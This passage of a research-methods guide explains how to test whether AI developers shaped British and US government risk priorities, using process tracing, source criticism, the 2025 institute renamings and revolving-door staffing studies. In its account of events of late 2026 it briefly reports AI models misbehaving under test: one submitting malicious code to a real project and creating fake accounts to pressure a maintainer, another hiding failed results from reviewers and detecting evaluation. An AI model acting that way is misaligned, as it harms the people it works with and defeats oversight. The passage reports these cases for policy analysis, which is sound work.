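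The claim about misuse also needs the reverse comparison, because companies may have influenced governments most by getting other risks left out. The researcher lists everything in the draft, notes who asked for each item's removal, and checks what is missing from the final text. Suppose that a draft AI strategy has 50 provisions and developers object to 10 of them. The final strategy omits 6 of those 10, or 60 per cent, but only 8 of the other 40, or 20 per cent. That difference would suggest that developers had influence. But if security agencies had objected to five of the same six provisions, only one of the six deletions would have been requested by developers alone.

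A risk that never reached a draft is even harder to detect. If officials had dropped misalignment from their plans after an early conversation with a developer, the first published draft would not mention it, and neither the wording nor the list of deletions would reveal the omission. The researcher would need the lists of risks that officials made before drafting, or an official who remembers what was on them.

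## Tracing how one decision was made

To find out why officials made a decision, a researcher has to reconstruct how they made it. Process tracing does this by working out who told whom what, on which date, and what changed afterwards.

### From a dated decision to a list of traces

The work starts with one decision that somebody made at a particular time, such as "On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute". A broad change such as "Britain came to worry about misuse" can't be traced in this way because it has no single author or date. An announcement gives only the latest possible date for a decision, since ministers often settle such matters weeks earlier. It helps to establish the real date early on, because nothing a company said after that date could have influenced the decision.

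The researcher then lists the steps that each explanation requires. If developers persuaded a government to put misuse first, all of these must have happened:

1. A developer made the case to someone in government.
2. The argument reached somebody with a say in the decision.
3. That person changed their mind, or changed a plan.
4. The change survived comments from other departments.
5. The final decision included it.

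If the decision came instead from concern the government already had, then security staff must have judged misuse to be the worst danger, policy officials must have heard this from them, and those officials would have acted on it whatever developers said.

Before searching, the researcher notes what trace each step should leave, who would hold it, and how likely it is to be public. A developer's argument might leave a slide deck or a line in a meeting log, and a changed plan should leave two versions with different dates. A change of mind may leave no trace. These notes are most useful when a trace is missing, because the researcher can then check whether they should have expected to find it.

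The date a researcher starts from can determine the conclusion. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Six months later, governments at his Bletchley Park summit declared particular concern about AI risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. A researcher who began the British account in January 2025 would miss both events, find officials already worried about misuse, and might attribute the decision to that existing concern. The search should therefore go back to a time before officials had heard from developers about AI risks, if there was one. The researcher can stop when several new sources in a row add nothing that would change the ranking of the explanations.

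### Four tests for a piece of evidence

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four kinds of test, based on whether we would almost certainly find a piece of evidence if the explanation were true, and whether we would almost certainly not find it if the explanation were false. The table applies his tests to company influence, with invented examples.

| Test | If the evidence turns up, company influence is | If a thorough search finds nothing, it is | Invented example |
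|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely | A developer's chief executive met the minister a month before the decision |
| Hoop | Still possible | Ruled out, or nearly so | Some developer raised misuse with the government before it decided |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed, or nearly so | Hardly affected | An official wrote to a colleague that a company's briefing had changed their mind about what to put first |
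| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, with its rivals ruled out | Ruled out | A complete drafting log, which records who asked for every change, names a developer as the source of this one |

People often misuse the hoop test. An explanation fails it only if the evidence it requires does not exist, and a researcher cannot establish that there was no contact from a log that leaves out phone calls. Doubly decisive evidence is very rare because it needs a record that is both complete and open. Most evidence falls somewhere between the four types, and some researchers prefer to express its strength as a number.

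### What each kind of source leaves out

Successive drafts show that a text changed and roughly when, but seldom why. Comparing them also can't reveal that an official left something out of the first draft because a developer was bound to object.

**Freedom-of-information releases** contain the private emails and briefing notes that process tracing needs, but British departments can withhold papers about how they formed a policy, and material from the security and intelligence services is exempt outright. A developer's email is therefore more likely to be released than a briefing from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Anyone who relies on released papers will tend to find company influence even where the intelligence services persuaded the government.

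The AI Security Institute's page on the British government's website lists it under the Cabinet Office, but the institute's own website still lists it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A request about the institute's 2025 renaming should therefore go to both departments.

**Meeting logs** show who had access to decision-makers. Britain publishes lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, with a few words on the purpose of each, such as "to discuss AI". The lists leave out most of the officials who write the drafts. **Calendars** can cover more people, but they show what was planned, and meetings get cancelled or turn to another subject. They also leave out unplanned conversations.

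Testimony to a parliamentary committee is public and dated, and witnesses may be punished for lying. But they still choose which reasons to give, and a minister who had several reasons for a decision will usually give the best-sounding one first.

**Interviews** can reveal what nobody wrote down, and Dür values them because a researcher can challenge the answers. But officials may deny that lobbyists influenced them, lobbyists may exaggerate their influence, and even honest people mix what they learned later into their memories or connect unrelated events. Researchers also tend to interview whoever is easiest to reach, which in Brussels often means Commission officials with a stake in one version of events. One precaution is to ask an official, a lobbyist and a rival lobbyist for their accounts separately, and only then show them the documents.

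### Dür's five difficulties

Dür names five difficulties with using process tracing to measure influence. The most important is that a gap in the record can look like proof that nothing happened. Missing evidence counts against influence only to the extent that the lobbying would have left a trace and someone would have found it. An absence of recorded contacts is therefore substantial evidence in a country with a complete public register of them, but weak evidence in most countries.

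The second difficulty is that there are often no other sources to check interviews against. The third is that there is no standard for how much influence counts as a lot, which was the problem with the study of the oil companies' forum. Researchers studying an AI institute should therefore decide in advance whether they are explaining its name, its list of risks, or its staff's daily work.

Fourth, the amount of lobbying is a poor guide to its effect. Dür points out that the European Commission probably anticipates farmers' reactions before it proposes agricultural reforms, so farm groups may have little to lobby about. A group may also lobby hard on a hopeless cause to impress its members.

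The fifth difficulty is that a few cases may not represent the rest. Researchers favour contentious decisions that attracted publicity, so Dür doubts that even many such studies together would give a reliable general answer. Researchers can partly address this by picking a case where the explanation is least likely to hold. For example, if developers had changed the priorities of a defence ministry with its own weapons experts, they could plausibly have changed those of a small ministry with none.

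### How Britain's institute changed its name

Kyle announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, tied the name to the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would gain a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change".

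Ministers had earlier described the remit differently. SC Magazine UK's *More Than a Name* says the original announcement was that the institute would test new types of AI to learn what each model could do. In a speech in October 2023, Sunak said it would explore all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation to the most extreme. The stated remit therefore changed in at least one way, by dropping bias. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, as saying that its focus had been on security "from the start". He was well placed to know, but he also had an interest in playing down the change.

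Misalignment remained among the government's stated concerns. On 24 February, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee, and cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users. The press release had not made this point, but his statement to Parliament the same day did, in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Anyone who coded only the press release would have concluded that the government was interested only in misuse. At the time, Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that the institute would turn from "the risks of AI" to cybersecurity and crime, a bigger change than the official papers described.

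The institute's later work is more consistent with the letter than with the press release. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, with Anthropic among the backers. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the ability to catch misbehaving AI agents as a priority research area. This doesn't show how staff divided their time in spring 2025, but the evidence is against Britain having swapped misalignment for misuse. Anyone who claims that developers caused such a swap first has to show that it happened.

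Developers certainly had access to the government. The press release that announced the new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic and included a friendly statement from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Ministers hoped for similar deals with other companies. The timing is only weak, "straw-in-the-wind" evidence that developers influenced the decision, because the agreement concerned public services and scientific research, and a government seeking deals with AI companies might well announce both pieces of news on the same day anyway.

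Kyle's statement to Parliament is another piece of weak evidence for company influence. He said that US companies had "led the way in taking security risks seriously", a compliment missing from his letter to Onwurah. This shows that he had noticed the companies' emphasis, as company influence requires, but he might have said the same out of politeness. No public document shows a developer asking for the new name or for bias to be dropped from the institute's work. Bhatti's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, from a technology think tank, criticised the result and argued for an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good ways of using AI.

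Several rival explanations also fit. Ministers may have been following Washington, since Britain had joined the United States days earlier in refusing to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit. Computing linked that refusal to the new name, as did Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, in comments quoted by UKAuthority. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute described a turn towards using AI in defence, with the government acting partly as a customer, at a time when AI companies were announcing national security work.

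Kyle himself cited public expectations and a rise over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security, but he gave no source for the rise. The second reason supports prior concern if the institute's own tests revealed the rise, but company influence if he learned of it from developers' reports.

A dated email could rule out some of these explanations. If officials had proposed the name before Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, the explanation that they were following his administration would fail a hoop test. If the name first appeared in late January 2025, that explanation would remain possible, but so would most of the others.

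### How the American institute changed its name and task

The American change came on 3 June 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would test AI for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", look for weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, resist "burdensome" foreign regulation, and serve as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government.

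That last phrase looks like conclusive evidence that OpenAI influenced the decision. In its March letter about the AI Action Plan, OpenAI had suggested remaking the institute as part of a voluntary partnership that gave companies a single "front door" to the federal government. Less than three months later, the Commerce Department seemed to provide one.

But President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had already made the institute the government's primary point of contact with private AI developers for voluntary testing, so officials could have taken the role from existing government policy. OpenAI had also wanted the partnership to bring relief from state AI laws, but the June statement does not mention such relief.

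Another change matters more for risk priorities. The memorandum directed the institute to test whether models could help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, and whether they could carry out malicious acts autonomously or automate the development of other dangerous models. The June list kept cyberattacks and weapons but left out autonomy, the item closest to misalignment.

The mixed explanation predicts this kind of narrowing, but the narrowing is weak evidence that developers caused it. The words "such as" leave the list open, and "demonstrable" suggests that officials preferred risks they could already measure. To attribute the change to developers, a researcher would need evidence that they asked officials to drop autonomy before June, and some sign that officials acted on the request.

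Accounts of why the institute survived also differ. Writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie credited support from lawmakers, industry groups and the public. Lutnick instead talked about ending censorship and regulation imposed "under the guise of national security". Government summaries can also omit relevant details. When NIST (2025), the centre's parent agency, described the change to its advisory committee that month, it mentioned the centre's role as industry contact but left out the list of risks.

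The two governments shared one new interest, which was foreign models. Kyle had told his institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". In September 2025 the American centre published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had caused alarm that January. R1 could have prompted this interest in both governments, though American developers were also warning about China.

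The table sets the public record against the five steps that company influence requires.

| Step | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A developer made the case | Anthropic was in contact about other matters; no known request about the institute's remit | Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote about the institute in March |
| It reached someone with a say | No public record | The letters went to a White House consultation; no record shows that Lutnick's staff used them |
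| That person changed their mind or plan | No public drafts or options papers | A second-hand press report that officials had planned to gut the institute |
| The change survived other departments' comments | No public record | No public record |
| The final decision included it | Misuse first, bias out, risks from the models themselves kept | Weapons and cyberattacks kept, autonomy not mentioned |

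The three middle rows, where smoking-gun evidence would most likely appear, are almost empty. So far, company influence is possible but unproven in both cases. The explanation that governments were already concerned has somewhat better support, because both had written about weapons and cyberattacks before 2025, although developers were already talking to those governments by then.

Names are poor evidence of risk priorities in any case. By October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) was referring to a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, evidently the American centre renamed again. Trump wanted people to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so a researcher would be wrong to take the latest name as a sign of a new risk priority. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s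 Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter's use of the term while every flight in the country was grounded.

### Britain's call for human control in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and AI that serves the public good. Keeping AI from "bad actors" comes at the end of the fourth. This order is nearly the reverse of the priorities that companies are supposed to have given governments, so it is a useful contrast with 2025.

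Concern about keeping AI under control had been growing for months. In May, the institute published a paper on the loss of oversight. In July, during one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 22 September that Burnham would use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to broker a global agreement on AI. In his speech to the United Nations that day, according to *UK PM Andy Burnham Tells UN* (2026), he also announced a partnership with the United States on AI defence to protect critical infrastructure.

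Warnings continued in October, some from people close to the developers. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who had written a paper with leading OpenAI and Anthropic researchers, said companies often ran models internally without safeguards. Ten days later, the institute wrote that risks were emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their systems.

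Then several things happened within about a week. Hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had helped them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). On Saturday 28 November he spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and asked what they were seeing in their research, how worried they were, and what governments should do.

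The institute's warning letter is dated the next day, and the government published it on the Monday, according to the official record (AI Security Institute, 2026). Its signatories, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), identify themselves as the institute's directors in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

The plan for a global agreement was public in September, before the cyberattack, the Saturday conversations and the letter, so none of them can have prompted it. They could still have changed what Burnham wanted the agreement to cover. Comparing his September speech with the four guardrails would show whether he added human control later. Burnham had not yet spoken to Sam Altman of OpenAI at the time of the statement, so that conversation cannot have shaped it, although OpenAI's publications might have.

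We can't use the order of events to separate the effect of the institute's advice from that of the companies'. The letter is dated a day after the Saturday conversations, but Burnham had also been talking to the institute over the preceding days, and officials often put a warning in writing after giving it in person.

Some of the institute's evidence came from developers. The letter used OpenAI's figures on its research agents and Anthropic's estimate that AI had led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). Only the companies could have supplied these. The institute also ran its own tests on GPT-6.2 Astra, a new OpenAI model, and found that it hid failed results from reviewers and suspected in 85 per cent of runs that someone was examining it. Without the companies' figures, the institute would have had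 a weaker case that AI was speeding up its own development, but much the same case that oversight was getting harder.

CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports Burnham's own explanation, that self-improving AI had come "a lot closer in recent months". That progress would be a common source for the companies' framing and the government's priorities, since developers and officials were both watching it. Burnham, the new prime minister, may also have cared more about the subject than his predecessor.

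The cyberattack is a natural test of how far one incident can set a priority. It was misuse by outsiders and had hit the government itself. Burnham responded with an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences, but he still led with human control. It is harder to infer priorities from the spending, because the Budget had put £500 million into a package that covered testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, and no breakdown was published.

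Close contact with developers therefore did not stop a government from putting control of AI systems ahead of misuse. That counts against the strongest version of the claim that companies shaped governments' priorities, but not against the weaker claim that governments worry about whatever developers are stressing at the time. Developers may also have influenced the government's response to the risks more than its view of what the risks were. In October the institute had said it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers, and in November Burnham asked companies to be transparent rather than requiring it. Notes of the Saturday conversations, and drafts of Monday's statement from before and after them, would show whether Amodei or Hassabis changed anything.

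## Using staffing records

The biggest gap in the public record of how the British and American AI institutes changed in 2025 is evidence of whether and when officials changed their minds. Staffing records can help fill it, because someone who leaves an AI company for a government post may bring the company's view of risk with them, without any meeting or letter. The movement of people in either direction between government and the industry concerned is called the *revolving door*. Some people keep ties to both sides after they move.

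### Four routes and when each should take effect

*Revolving door* (Katic, 2026) classifies job moves by whether a person enters or leaves government, moves immediately or after a delay, and holds the two jobs one after the other or at the same time. Four routes matter for testing whether companies' framing shaped governments' risk priorities.

| Route | How it could lead a government to stress misuse | When the effect should appear |
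|---|---|---|
| Arrival from an AI company | The new official ranks risks as colleagues at the company did | After the person starts, in the work they control |
| Departure to an AI company | The former official tells the company whom to approach and what will persuade them | After the person leaves, fading as their contacts move on |
| Expected departure | An official tries to please or impress companies that might hire them | Before the person leaves, and most when companies are hiring |
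| Outside pay | A fellow or adviser shares the concerns of whoever funds the post | During the placement, and perhaps for a while afterwards |

Timing alone can rule out some explanations. If a government made misuse its top AI risk priority in March and hired someone from an AI developer in June, the hire can't explain the priority.

Governments also have their own reasons for hiring from industry. In *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door between U.S. Regulatory Agencies*, Katic (2015) studied the careers of every commissioner on 17 independent US commissions from 1887 to 2000. Katic found support for the idea that commissions hire from industry to learn how to regulate and to win the industry's backing for new rules.

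The best evidence on expected departures comes from the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) found that examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. The effect was strongest in years when firms were recruiting examiners. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) found subtler evidence in payroll data on 22 million US federal employees. An unusual number earned just less than the base salary above which limits on later jobs apply. According to Drexel LeBow, the business school where one of the three worked, they estimated that abolishing the limits would make regulators almost 3 per cent more lenient.

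Hoping for an industry job can also make an official stricter. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) reviews several studies in which tough regulators were more likely to move to industry, perhaps because toughness showed employers their ability. An evaluator who hopes to join an AI developer might therefore go easy on its models, or might search for alarming capabilities to show their skill. A researcher has to state in advance which behavior the explanation predicts.

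### What studies of other industries found

The classic study of arrivals from industry is William Gormley's 1979 study of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting. Commissioners who had worked in broadcasting were more likely than their colleagues to side with the industry. This doesn't show that their old jobs changed their views, because a president might have picked broadcasters to get a friendly commission. The result also may not be robust. Jeffrey Cohen extended the analysis in 1986 and, as Emery and Faccio read him, found that an industry background did not help explain how commissioners voted. But Dwidar and Thomas, in *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, cite Cohen's article as further evidence of a connection.

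A later study of the FCC, published by Pawel Popiel in 2020 and summarised by NewsLab, comes closer to testing framing because it measured what commissioners talked about. Popiel used a computer to sort 7,530 speeches and statements from 1994 to 2017 into 24 topics. Commissioners who had worked in the industry before or after their terms gave some topics a different amount of attention from those who had not. Attention also differed by party. Because the study counted industry work before and after a term together, it can't show whether commissioners brought an emphasis with them or adopted it with a later job in mind.

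Katic separated these possibilities in a study of the US Department of Agriculture and the companies that needed its approval for genetically modified seeds between 1995 and 2010. Companies with ties to a regulator got better results while that person was at the department, but not after the person joined the company. This suggests that the advantage came from influence in office rather than from expertise the company later acquired. Companies with poor regulatory records were also more likely to form such ties, so simply comparing connected and unconnected companies would have been misleading.

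When officials leave government, it is hard to separate the effect of what they know from the effect of whom they know. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists lost a contact but knew as much as before. Their revenue fell immediately by 24 per cent, and the fall lasted a long time. Clients were evidently paying for access, though the study does not show that the access had changed any policy.

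Emery and Faccio followed 420,153 people in top jobs at 12,869 firms. Some firms appointed people who had left a federal agency within the previous two years. In the years after such an appointment, a firm's yearly chance of winning a contract from that agency was 74 to 87 per cent higher than it had been three or more years before the appointment. Firms that appointed people who had left longer ago saw no such increase, which suggests that knowledge and contacts go out of date. But the chance was already 75 per cent higher in the year before the appointment. Firms may hire an agency's former officials because they already expect to do business with it, and an AI developer may hire a security official for the same reason.

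### What Dwidar and Thomas's null result covers

If former officials make lobbying more effective, the groups that employ them should get more of their own wording into government rules. Dwidar and Thomas tested this on a random sample of 50 interest groups active in US national politics from 2000 to 2016, balanced to reflect the subjects on which groups lobby. Just over half were business or trade groups. The study covered all 1,849 comments that the groups had sent on 1,674 proposed rules from 86 agencies. Dwidar and Thomas measured influence by counting the words in each comment that belonged to phrases of at least six words also found in the final rule. The average was 176 words per comment.

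Of the groups' 749 lobbyists, 418 had worked for the federal government. The analysis found no reliable relationship between the share of former officials among a group's lobbyists and the amount of the group's wording in final rules. It controlled for the comment's length, the words it shared with the proposed rule, the rule's complexity, the number of comments the rule attracted, and the group's revenue and type. The result was the same when the analysis used the number of former officials instead of their share, included only those from federal agencies, or weighted them by seniority.

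Agencies often summarise comments when they publish a rule, which could have inflated the matches. Dwidar and Thomas were able to cut these summaries out of 58 per cent of the rules, and the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.98.

The conclusion that hiring former officials has "no bearing" on success is stronger than a null result can support. The main models used 610 observations, about a third of the number of comments. Only 49 of the lobbyists had worked in a federal agency, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate advantage for them.

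The study undermines the assumption that a group employing former officials must be getting what it asks for in written consultations. If a developer hired a former official and the developer's wording later appeared in a rule, a researcher would need more evidence before attributing this to the hire.

The study can't rule out influence before an agency publishes a proposal. At that stage officials talk privately with groups they choose to invite, and Dwidar and Thomas suggest that former officials may be most useful then. The study also leaves out lobbying that stopped a rule altogether, since there was no final text to compare. Agencies formally withdrew fewer than 2 per cent of the proposals, however. Finally, the study covers people who left government to lobby it. It doesn't cover people who move from a company into a government office, which is the route that matters most for the claim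 about AI.

### Building the record

Lobbying disclosures are a poor place to start because they miss many former officials. LaPira and Thomas (2014), in *Revolving door lobbyists and interest representation*, checked the careers of about 1,600 lobbyists against almost 50,000 disclosure reports. Lobbyists did not have to keep repeating that they had once been officials, so most reports omitted this. In their 2017 book, disclosures identified 22 per cent of lobbyists as former officials, while a manual search found 52 per cent. Dwidar and Thomas found almost the same gap in another sample, 23 per cent against 56 per cent.

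An undercount this large can hide a real effect. If 22 of every 100 lobbyists have a flag and 52 are really former officials, then 30 of the 78 without a flag are former officials too:

$$\frac{52-22}{100-22} = \frac{30}{78} \approx 38\%$$

Suppose former officials succeed 10 percentage points more often than other lobbyists, and the flagged ones are typical. The unflagged comparison group would then be 38 per cent former officials, so flagged lobbyists would succeed only about 6 points more often than unflagged ones.

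It's better to start from a list of government posts than from a list of people who moved to AI companies, because the second list leaves out officials who went elsewhere. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, published *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), which found over 100 former senior officials at AI companies by searching for them. The list provides useful leads but doesn't show how many of their colleagues went to universities, banks or law firms. It also counts chip makers, consultancies and some investment firms as AI companies. Japan has much better data. *How Firms, Bureaucrats, and Ministries Benefit from the Revolving Door* (2026) used records of the first job every former civil servant took after leaving government, and found that high-ranking officials from elite economic ministries were more likely than others to join for-profit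 firms.

For AI, the list should include each post whose holder could change a risk priority, such as the head of a testing institute, its research director, the main drafter of a national strategy and the minister's technology adviser. The researcher then finds everyone who has held each post since before developers began making their case. Official biographies, archived staff pages and professional networking profiles supply most job histories. The researcher should save copies, because people edit their profiles. The record should include what each person worked on at the company, since a biosecurity tester and a sales director would bring different concerns.

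Reliable dates of government service can be hard to find. LaPira and Thomas could not find them for more than half of their sample. A study of expected departures also needs the date job talks began. In the United States, senior officials who file public financial disclosures must tell their ethics office within three working days of starting to negotiate with a private employer. A freedom-of-information request for these notices might supply that date.

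Job titles are weak evidence of who was responsible for what. An "AI adviser" may work mostly on data centres, while a civil servant whose title doesn't mention AI may write the passage on biological weapons. Drafts, committee lists and sign-off sheets are better evidence.

The researcher should also record officials' shares and other financial interests, and any *recusal*, which is an official's withdrawal from a decision because of a conflict of interest. An official recused from a contract with a former employer may still be free to decide which risks the whole government should put first. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* explains that the rules for people who leave government focus on former officials who try to influence their old colleagues on someone's behalf. A former official who instead coaches a developer's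 lobbyists behind the scenes may never appear in a lobbying record.

### Documented moves up to late 2026

The table lists some of the best-documented moves as examples, so it can't be used to estimate how common such moves are.

| Person | Industry role | Government role |
|---|---|---|
| **Into government** | | |
| Paul Christiano | Researcher at OpenAI until 2021, then head of a nonprofit | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute from 2024 |
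| Michael Kratsios | Managing director at Scale AI, a data company | President Trump's science and technology adviser from 2025 |
| David Sacks | Venture capitalist | White House adviser on AI from 2025 |
| Sriram Krishnan | General partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | White House senior adviser on AI policy |
| Jade Leung | Governance specialist at OpenAI | Chief technology officer of Britain's AI institute |
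| Geoffrey Irving | Researcher at OpenAI, then Google DeepMind | Research director, later chief scientist, of Britain's AI institute |
| **Out of government** | | |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Anthropic, from March 2025 | White House economic adviser, then first director of the US AI Safety Institute |
| Tarun Chhabra | Anthropic | Technology coordinator at the National Security Council |
| Ben Buchanan | Adviser to Anthropic | President Biden's special adviser on AI |
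| Rishi Sunak | Adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, from October 2025 | British prime minister, 2022–24 |
| George Osborne | OpenAI, announced December 2025 | British chancellor, 2010–16 |

The Revolving Door Project (2026) lists Kratsios and Sacks among what it calls "AI villains", and Common Dreams reports Krishnan's move. The Daily Beast reports the three American moves to Anthropic, as well as that of Benjamin Merkel, a former White House liaison to the Senate. It introduces Kelly by her White House job, so a researcher who relied on one news story could miss her time as director of the institute, which matters much more here.

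What people worked on before they joined government can reverse the prediction. Christiano and Irving are best known for research on misalignment. If they brought their concerns with them, they would have pushed the two institutes towards misalignment, the opposite of what we would expect if the claim about companies were true. Britain's institute did keep working on misalignment after 2025. It may have hired Irving because it was already interested in the subject, but either way, having worked for a developer is a poor proxy for wanting governments to focus on misuse.

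The people who joined the White House in 2025 fit the claim a little better. Krishnan's old firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had asked the government to punish bad actors rather than put speculative rules on developers, and Kratsios and Sacks both signed the AI Action Plan. But none of the three came from a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models. Kratsios had also been the US government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, so he could equally count as a returning official. A researcher would need drafts showing who wrote what before attributing the Plan's passages on misuse to any of them.

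The officials who left for Anthropic did so after the Biden administration had ended. Anthropic could have shaped that administration's priorities through them only if they were already hoping for such jobs, and there is no public evidence that they were. Chhabra may even have brought the government's ideas to Anthropic. He was at the National Security Council when Biden signed a 2024 memorandum directing the AI institute to test for cyberattacks and weapons. A company that hires someone like him learns how security officials think, which is what we would expect if developers were copying governments. Osborne left office years before ministers began to rank AI risks, so his case is relevant only to OpenAI's access to government since he joined.

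According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Buchanan also received outside pay, because Georgetown University kept paying his salary while he worked for the government. He came from CSET, a Georgetown research centre that the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy then funded almost entirely. The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021.

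The connection is indirect, and several steps in it are weak. The government reimbursed Georgetown each month, so taxpayers ultimately paid him. Anthropic was only just starting up, and an investor's donations to a foundation don't make the foundation's grantees representatives of the company. If the foundation's interest in AI risk did reach both Anthropic and the White House, that would be a common source of influence, not a company persuading a government. It would still be sensible to record who funded each fellowship, since the official payroll may not.

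Advisers can also hold industry and government jobs at the same time. The Revolving Door Project complains that Trump has made technology executives "special government employees", a status for temporary or part-time officials, and has filled his science council with investors. A study that looks only for people who left one job for another would miss these advisers.

### Separating expertise from influence

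A government that wants to test advanced models has to hire people who understand them, and many of those people have worked for the developers. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government as a defence against industry influence, but the quickest way to do that is to hire from the industry. Offices that take AI risk most seriously will therefore tend to employ the most former company staff, even if those staff don't change anyone's mind.

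Officials' expertise can also shape their priorities, even if they feel no loyalty to a company. Someone who has spent three years testing whether models help with biological weapons will probably propose more such tests, because they know how to run them. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher can compare how an official treats different companies. Expertise should improve the tests of every developer's models, whereas loyalty should make an official more lenient toward a former employer. If the official shares the company's view of which risks matter, the tests may be equally strict for everyone but cover a different set of dangers, and only this third pattern is evidence about framing.

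**Comparing an office before and after an arrival** helps if there is a similar office with no such arrival. In an invented example, an institute hires a developer's researcher to run its tests, and over the next year the share of tests on misuse rises from 40 to 60 per cent. In a similar office, led throughout by the same person from a university, the share rises from 40 to 54 per cent. Most of the increase would probably have happened anyway, which leaves 6 points that the arrival might explain. Those 6 points would be doubtful if the first institute's share had already been rising faster before the researcher came. This is worth checking because Emery and Faccio found that contracts increased in the year before an appointment.

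**Comparing hires from different backgrounds** helps separate the effect of companies' framing from that of expertise. The researcher finds people who moved into similar government posts from developers, universities and security agencies. Coders who don't know each person's background then score what the person wrote about AI risk before the appointment and what the office did afterwards. If staff bring their companies' framing with them, offices should shift their priorities further towards misuse risks under people from companies than under equally expert people from universities. If ministers or security agencies had already set the priority, the office should do much the same work whoever runs it.

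Researchers can adapt the method of Blanes i Vidal and colleagues to study departures. If an office's attention to misuse falls soon after an official from a developer leaves, and the threats and budget have not changed, that official probably influenced the office's priorities. If attention stays the same, the official may have persuaded everyone else, or may never have had much effect.

All three designs have small samples because few people hold these posts. Suppose that six comparable offices each appoint a new head, three from companies and three from elsewhere, and that the three offices that move furthest towards misuse are exactly the three with company hires. There are 20 ways to choose three offices from six, so this pattern would occur by chance one time in 20. If only two of those three offices had company hires, the probability of a match at least that good would be 10 in 20,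 and the staffing data would be no help without documents showing what each person did.

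## Comparing governments with different exposure to US developers

Staffing records and drafts can show how a company might have reached officials, but not what those officials would have done without the company's involvement. Comparing governments can give a rough idea of that. If developers' framing drives risk priorities, governments with more exposure to US developers should give misuse more weight than those with less, and should shift towards misuse after their exposure rises.

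The second prediction is the better test. Governments differ in lasting ways, such as their enemies and the strength of their intelligence services, so a difference in how much they stress misuse may long predate OpenAI. These lasting differences can't easily explain a shift that follows a rise in contact with developers and doesn't happen in governments without that rise.

### Measuring exposure

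The available indicators measure either contact with developers or dependence on them, and each has a weakness.

| Indicator | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' offices in the country | Contact | An office may only sell software |
| Lobbying spending | Contact | Reports seldom separate AI risk from tax or competition law |
| Recorded meetings | Contact | Governments differ in whose meetings they publish |
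| Testing agreements | Contact | Governments already worried about misuse may seek them out |
| Submissions to consultations | Contact | The number depends on how officials run the consultation |
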